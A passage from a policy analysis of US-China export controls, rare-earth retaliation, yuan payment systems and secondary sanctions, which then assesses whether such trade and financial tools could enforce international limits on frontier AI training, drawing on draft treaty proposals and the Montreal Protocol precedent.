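| Companies owned by listed parties | Covered at 50% | Covered at 50%, licences normally refused |

For example, a Japanese company selling $10,000 of listed magnets to a German carmaker would have needed a Chinese licence if the magnets contained $10 of listed Chinese rare earths. Under the American 25% threshold, a sale of the same value would have needed a licence only if the controlled content exceeded $2,500.

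MOFCOM also planned to review licences case by case if the goods were for making logic chips of 14 nm or below, advanced memory chips or the tools to make them, or for developing AI with potential military uses. This would have given Beijing some influence over TSMC, Samsung and ASML, the companies Washington relies on to restrict China.

### The truce and its extensions

Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods the day after the announcement, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth controls. The parts of Announcement 61 that covered foreign-made goods were suspended before they were due to take effect on 1 December, so it remains unknown whether Beijing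 could have traced, for example, $10 of metal through a Japanese factory.

China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). But it kept its April 2025 licensing system, so it could still slow magnet exports.

The affiliates rule had already caused trouble for an ally. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the rule covered it. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia on 30 September 2025, citing concerns about how its Chinese chief executive was running it. Beijing then stopped Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting, and carmakers in Europe and Japan soon ran short of chips. Exports resumed after Trump and Xi reached their deal.

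In September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months. Both governments extended their suspensions in November.

| Suspended measure | Original expiry | New expiry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth and battery controls of October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

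MOFCOM gave no details beyond the new date for its rare-earth controls, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS left its rule unchanged and did not consider the public comments on it, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out. Unless BIS acts again, its restrictions will return when the suspension ends.

This is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation making Washington suspend an export rule. The deal also covered tariffs and farm goods, so the rare-earth threat may not have been the only reason. But BIS had presented the affiliates rule as a way to close a serious loophole, and suspended it six weeks after issuing it.

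Both sides have continued to add other restrictions during the truce. In June 2026 China put ten American firms on its export control list, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply chain for magnets (Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026)). BIS introduced its rule on remote access to chips on 19 November. China's foreign ministry had warned of countermeasures, but five days later MOFCOM extended the suspension on gallium and the other minerals, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Beijing may be reserving its strongest countermeasure for measures as broad as the affiliates rule.

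Before announcing a broad measure, a drafter should therefore find out what the target can withhold. In the earlier example, a stockpile that halved the damage from retaliation would cut its expected cost from $8 billion to $4 billion. This would reduce the total to $8 billion, and Washington would again be willing to act. Stockpiles of magnets and heavy rare earths are cheap compared with the car production they protect, but they help only until they run out. Naming the 50 most important subsidiaries would also have been less provocative than covering every one, though Chinese companies could have replaced some with new ones.

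### Paying without dollars

China's slower response is to make it easier to pay in yuan. Its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than the year before. CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments, handles about $1.8 trillion a day, so it matches CIPS's annual total in under three weeks.

The yuan is still used far less than the dollar worldwide. In an April 2025 survey by the Bank for International Settlements, the dollar was on one side of 89% of foreign-exchange trades, slightly more than in 2022, and the yuan was on one side of 8.5%. The yuan's share of payments through SWIFT was around 3% in 2025, down from a peak of almost 5% in 2024. SWIFT's figures exclude payments that banks arrange entirely through CIPS, so the true share is somewhat higher.

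China's own trade has changed much more. The yuan now accounts for over half of China's cross-border receipts and payments, up from almost none in 2010. This share matters more for sanctions on Iran than the world figures do, because a Chinese refinery and its supplier only need a currency that both will accept. Iran can spend yuan on Chinese machinery, but would have trouble converting large sums into anything else because China restricts the movement of capital.

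Paying in yuan makes a deal harder for American officials to see, which lowers p. It doesn't lower L for a bank that needs dollars for its other customers, because secondary sanctions can punish that bank even for a yuan payment. That is probably why the sanctioned banks in Matvos and Neiman's study lost yuan correspondents too. To get around American pressure, China needs more banks like Kunlun that have little dollar business to lose, and a larger CIPS makes such banks more useful.

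### Does overuse wear the tool out?

In 2016 Treasury Secretary Jack Lew warned that overusing sanctions could drive business away from the American financial system. The United States went on to use them much more. The Treasury counted 912 sanctions designations in 2000 and 9,421 in 2021, before most of the listings over Ukraine.

Central banks' reserves offer some support for Lew's warning. The dollar's share fell from about 71% in 1999 to 57% in late 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). But IMF economists found in 2022 that only a quarter of the shift up to then had gone into yuan. Most of the rest went into the currencies of countries that often join American sanctions, such as Australia and Canada, so fear of sanctions can't explain much of the shift. Gold purchases are better evidence, because foreign governments can't freeze gold that a country keeps at home. Central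 banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, after Western governments froze Russia's reserves.

Companies and banks have moved much less than central banks. Matvos and Neiman found little sign that banks in countries with few sanctions are moving to the yuan, as they should be if overuse of sanctions were driving them away. That could change, since payment systems become more attractive as more banks join them, but the figures so far suggest the process will take decades.

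Secondary sanctions can also lose force sooner for other reasons. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat who helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal, told NPR that Washington had already sanctioned every useful target in Iran and that "there are no new sanctions that are effective". He may be right about Iranian companies, but Washington has not sanctioned the large Chinese banks, and each new round that spares them gives other banks more reason to doubt the threat. Once Washington has cut off a bank, as it did with Kunlun, it can no longer use that threat against the bank unless it is willing to restore access.

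## Using these tools to enforce limits on AI development

American export rules for AI chips deny China something that American companies continue to use. AI restraint, meaning an agreed or imposed limit on developing the most capable AI systems, would bind everyone, including the country that enforces it. Washington could use the same legal tools for either aim, but they would have to be much more effective to enforce restraint. Denial succeeds if China stays several years behind, while a limit meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system fails as soon as one country builds it.

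Export controls and proposals to limit AI development have very different aims, as their thresholds show. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 lets a data centre rent Chinese companies the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s and ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a worldwide halt.

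On their assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, 760 would take 15 days, so a Chinese company could quickly break the treaty's ban while staying under BIS's threshold. The threshold still suits the BIS rule's aim of keeping Chinese companies from training the very largest models abroad, since a run of 10²⁶ operations would take those 760 chips more than four years.

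### Who has proposed using them

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to deny rivals advanced chips. It asked allies to adopt American chip controls and "not backfill", according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025), and recommended using the FDPR or secondary tariffs against those that did backfill. Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean* notes that the plan called for a "carrot and stick" strategy. The tariffs have been harder to impose since the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026. The MATCH Act would write much of the rest into law.

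The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also aimed to deny access to technology, but it extended American control to trained models. It required a licence to send the weights of certain advanced models anywhere in the world, with easier terms for a group of allies, according to National Law Review. The requirement covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

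An FDPR applied the same requirement to models trained abroad. The product test in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* covered weights from a foreign "plant" that depended on American technology, in effect a data centre with chips as its major component. A company in Abu Dhabi that had trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed permission from Washington to send the weights to a subsidiary in Brazil, even if no American had worked on the model.

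There is no evidence of how well this would have worked, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule before its 120-day compliance deadline (BIS 2025). A developer that couldn't get a licence could also have easily avoided the rule by publishing its weights for everyone. This loophole would be much worse for a policy meant to limit AI development than for one meant to deny others access to AI.

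*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to restraining AI development. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Countries might have to enforce both bans to keep their certificates, so each new member would add to the pressure on those outside.

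The scheme could start with a few large economies, according to Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. But it excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could keep its certificate while its army trained the most capable model in the world. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Belfield's related proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

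MIRI's draft is the strictest. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other and normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking tools to anyone else. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence, members would usually try trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans before turning to sabotage or military strikes. The threat of force would make the economic pressure more credible, but it would also make a mistake more harmful.

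### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a good precedent for using trade penalties to support a limit that binds everyone. From 1990 members had to stop importing the first controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting those chemicals to non-members. They also agreed to ban imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and air-conditioned cars, joined in 1992. By 2009 every United Nations member state had joined.

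Several other factors helped the Montreal Protocol's trade bans work. Members set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs and gave them ten extra years to comply. Chemical companies had substitutes that did nearly the same job, so a country gave up little by switching. The United States and other large producers were also cutting their own output. A state that wants the most capable AI has no comparable substitute, and a fund that paid it to stop would have to offer far more than the price of new refrigerants.

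The protocol's members also considered something like Trager and colleagues' import ban. It would have covered goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a controlled solvent, and in 1993 they decided it wasn't feasible. The use of AI would be even harder for a customs officer to detect, because a car looks the same whether its engineers used a certified model or an uncertified one. Members of an AI agreement could instead put a duty on everything from an uncertified country, which would be easy to collect but would punish exporters who had never used AI.

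### What the tools can reach

| Input | American reach in December 2026 | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New AI chips | FDPR, wherever the factory is | Chips made without American technology |
| Chipmaking tools | FDPR and allies' own controls | Older machines and servicing |
| Rented computing power | Remote-access rule | Smaller rentals and disputed authority |
| Installed chips | Licence for some changes of use | The chips keep working if the owner disobeys |
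| Model weights | No dedicated rule | Published weights are free to copy |
| Algorithms | Very little once published | Ideas spread through papers and staff |
| Staff | Rules on American persons, sanctions on individuals | Foreign researchers with no American ties |

The tools are strongest where a few companies make a physical product, and rented computing power is harder to control. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of AI chip importers as data centres there began renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS responded with the remote-access rule. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also requires a licence when a data centre uses large amounts of computing power to train or supply models for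 Chinese companies. BIS can therefore indirectly control some models even though it has dropped its rule on model weights.

Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule too. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs BIS's authorisation if it later starts providing the restricted access with covered chips. But BIS can't switch the chips off, so if the owner ignores BIS, Washington can only threaten penalties and stop future supplies. Scher and colleagues hope for chips with built-in controls that work remotely, and expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

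Secondary sanctions and export rules mostly can't control algorithms or staff. American law can restrict what Americans do abroad, and since 2022 BIS has required licences for some of their work with advanced Chinese fabs. Washington could also put a foreign researcher on the SDN list, but someone who is paid in yuan and doesn't plan to travel would lose little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They suggest interviews, employment monitoring and asylum for whistleblowers. They also cite a centre founded in 1994 that used salaries rather than threats to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

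Secondary sanctions can fill one gap in the FDPR because they can apply even when the product contains no American technology. A bank that lends to a data centre full of Huawei chips, or a company that insures the building, may have dollar accounts that sanctions could cut off. The president would probably need a new executive order to sanction them for financing a prohibited training run.

For these tools to enforce limits on AI development over decades, the choke point must last and outsiders must be able to detect breaches. Third parties must lose more from being cut off than from complying, however highly they value AI. The country making the threat must obey the limit itself, and others must believe its promises to lift penalties.

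### Will the choke point last?

Scher and colleagues describe a supply chain in which TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes EUV machines. China's output of advanced chips is still small by comparison. But Beijing is willing to make sacrifices for independence, as its handling of the H200 shows.

The H200 is an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best. Washington began licensing sales to China in January 2026, but AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that exports were still "minimal" in mid-July. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that Beijing began allowing limited imports for ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay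 outside mainland China.

By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters figure in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, that many chips would be worth $12 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the sales, or the figure may be too high.

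Beijing was refusing chips rated at about twice the speed of Huawei's newest. Threatening to withhold chips has less effect on a government that is already refusing them, and Chinese chipmakers gain the customers who would have bought them.

The choke point also weakens as developers learn to train models with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that needs 13,000 H100s for 90 days today would need about 1,400 in two years and 130 in a little over four. A state could then train it on chips bought before the restrictions began. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have saved nearly two years' worth of computing power by itself.

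Supporters reasonably reply that Chinese self-sufficiency in chips weakens a threat made by Washington alone much more than one made by both governments. If China joined the limit, Beijing could use its own export rules to cut off Chinese chipmakers' customers. Chips also age, so a state that can't replace them falls behind within a few years.

Gains in training efficiency are harder for supporters to address. MIRI proposes restricting research into better training methods, but trade penalties would do little to enforce that restriction. A cap on training might itself slow efficiency gains, because some methods save proportionally more compute on large runs than on small ones. But nobody knows by how much, and drafters should expect to lower the cap and the permitted cluster size over time.

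### Can outsiders see a breach?

Very large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land and electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If the computing power needed kept falling at the same annual rate, the 13,000-chip run would need fewer than 100 chips in under five years.

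From a satellite, a data centre that is training a new model may look much like one that answers customers' questions all day. Violations of the Montreal Protocol are easier to detect because banned chemicals can be measured in the atmosphere, whereas training leaves no similar trace there. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned chemical in the air was falling more slowly than expected, which pointed to new emissions. They later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

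Open-weight models create another problem, because someone who downloads one doesn't need a large training run to use or modify it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2025 that these models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The gap may have been wider in September 2026, when Xiaomi reported a score of about 46 for its best open model on an index where the leading closed model scored 58, though those scores don't convert neatly into months. If the lag is close to a year, a dangerous capability that one company reaches this year could be free to download next year, and secondary sanctions couldn't undo the release.

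Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using weights that are already public. Their proposed treaty instead limits further training of older models to 10²³ operations, a tenth of the limit for new ones. They would also combine intelligence gathering with inspections, chip registers and protection for informants.

Third-party governments can help enforce limits if they choose to. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Malaysia planned to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. A host government can inspect data centres that foreign agencies can only photograph, so the threat of penalties may be most useful for getting hosts to report on them.

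### Would a host state stop a training run?

The compliance inequality applies to states as well as banks. Suppose a foreign company wants to carry out a prohibited run at a data centre in a mid-sized country. G is the run's value to the host country. L, the host's loss from being cut off, is $60 billion over five years in chips, dollar banking and exports. The company's own government might punish the host for cancelling the run, which adds $3 billion to the expected cost of stopping. These figures are invented.

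The probability of punishment, p, depends on whether outsiders notice the run and whether they act. If they have a 90% chance of noticing and would then act 60% of the time, p is 54%. If the run is small enough that they have only a 30% chance of noticing, p falls to 18%.

| What the host wants | G | p = 54% | p = 18% | Stops if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent from the data centre | $4bn | Stops | Stops | 12% |
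| A national AI industry | $20bn | Stops | Carries on | 38% |
| A decisive military advantage | $100bn | Carries on | Carries on | Never stops |

A landlord state is easy to influence even when detection is poor, and most countries that host foreign data centres are probably closer to landlords than to military rivals. A state that wants its own industry will stop only if it expects to be caught, while one that thinks the model will determine the outcome of its next war won't stop for any penalty in this example. Washington could raise L by threatening all of that state's trade, but a government that feels its survival is at stake may place an almost unlimited value on G.

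Sanctions can also take effect too late to stop a training run. A bank that stops handling Iranian oil money after six months of warnings still cuts Iran's income from then on, but if a host gives in after six months, a 90-day training run is already over and someone may have copied the weights. Sanctions therefore have to deter the run in advance, or coalition members have to spot the preparations for it. Building a large data centre takes long enough to give them a chance, but converting an existing one may not.

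Supporters reply that G isn't fixed. Suppose the third state comes to believe the run has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost it $1 trillion. The expected loss of $100 billion cancels the whole gain, and the state would stop if p exceeded 5%. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this argument, since they expect leaders who understand the danger to want a halt.

The reply is weaker if the state thinks someone else will build the same system anyway, because it will then face most of that danger whether it stops or not, and should count only the extra risk from its own run. Scher and colleagues mention that Elon Musk has given a similar reason for staying in the race. Each remaining state would therefore be easier to persuade if others were visibly complying with a halt.

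Rewards could also help. Under MIRI's treaty, members can buy AI chips for permitted uses and outsiders normally can't, so a country that left the coalition would lose its hospital software and self-driving cars as well as its largest models. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent chips inside member countries, subject to monitoring, but say the coalition could ban that too. A ban would raise L, but it would also give outsiders another reason to build their own supply.

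### Does the sender keep the limit itself?

The United States has no binding cap on AI training. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. If the United States asked the Emirati or Malaysian government to cancel a training run, that government could fairly ask why American companies were free to carry out a larger one.

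The official reasons for the chip rules also suggest that the aim is denial. In announcing the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) called the United States the world leader in "super intelligence technology" and promised to promote American technology abroad. Promoting American technology is a reasonable aim for a trade policy, but it makes the rule hard to present as a sacrifice for everyone's safety.

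Washington hasn't strictly denied chips to China either. H200s bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charged a 25% duty on them. If that duty had applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed sales, it would have raised about $600 million in one quarter. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed address showed no sign of activity. Its owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front.

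The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had not explained why. The decision came a day after BIS released the remote-access rule, but it is weak evidence that Washington had become stricter, because Beijing had been refusing most of the chips for months.

The United States would also lose a good deal by limiting its own AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years into a joint American and Chinese pause. The bank Jefferies forecast that even the remote-access rule might cut Nvidia's 2027 data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*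 (2026). Nvidia said it had enough other customers to avoid any loss, but a cap on training would reduce demand from those customers too.

Supporters can point out that unequal rules sometimes last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to build them. Heckathorn's finding that hypocrisy can help cooperation start also supports their case. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty and built weapons, and North Korea left it to do so. The treaty survived this serious failure, but by MIRI's reasoning, even one extra developer of superintelligence would be too many.

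A better answer is for Washington and Beijing to bind each other before pressing anyone else. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Neither limits training, but MIRI's staged plan begins with transparency and confidence-building, so supporters can treat both as a possible first step. The full treaty would place American and Chinese inspectors at each other's training sites, which would also let other countries see that both were keeping to the limit.

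### Would anyone believe the offer of relief?

A state that cancels a training run gives up something it may not be able to get back, especially if its competitors continue. It needs to know that it will regain access to chips and bank accounts, and keep it. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 is a bad precedent, and chip policy has changed even faster. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, then relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026 and tightened its control of rented chips ten months later.

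BIS has also claimed that some past rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal. WilmerHale sees signs of a split within the government over the remote-access rule, which BIS said was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it may change again. A host that gave up a training run in return for chips could not be sure that the next official would honour the deal, rather than decide that the chips had always needed a licence.

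Supporters answer that a treaty would be harder to reverse than an American regulation. Under MIRI's draft, amendments need the agreement of both the United States and China, and a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. But either government could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body, which must authorise chip sales, so a host that satisfied Washington might still not get its chips if it had angered Beijing. The notice period would not physically stop a large power from leaving sooner, although it would be expected under the treaty to give up its chips first.

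Delivering relief in small, frequent instalments would require less trust. MIRI's treaty has each member update its register of chips every 90 days. A drafter could schedule a chip delivery after each accurate register, so that neither side ever had more than three months of compliance at stake. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. The host could receive these chips at the start, and the coalition could stop renewing approval if training resumed. But a single government could then shut down computers in the host's hospitals over an unrelated dispute, so the host would need protection too, perhaps a rule that approval continues unless inspectors find a breach.
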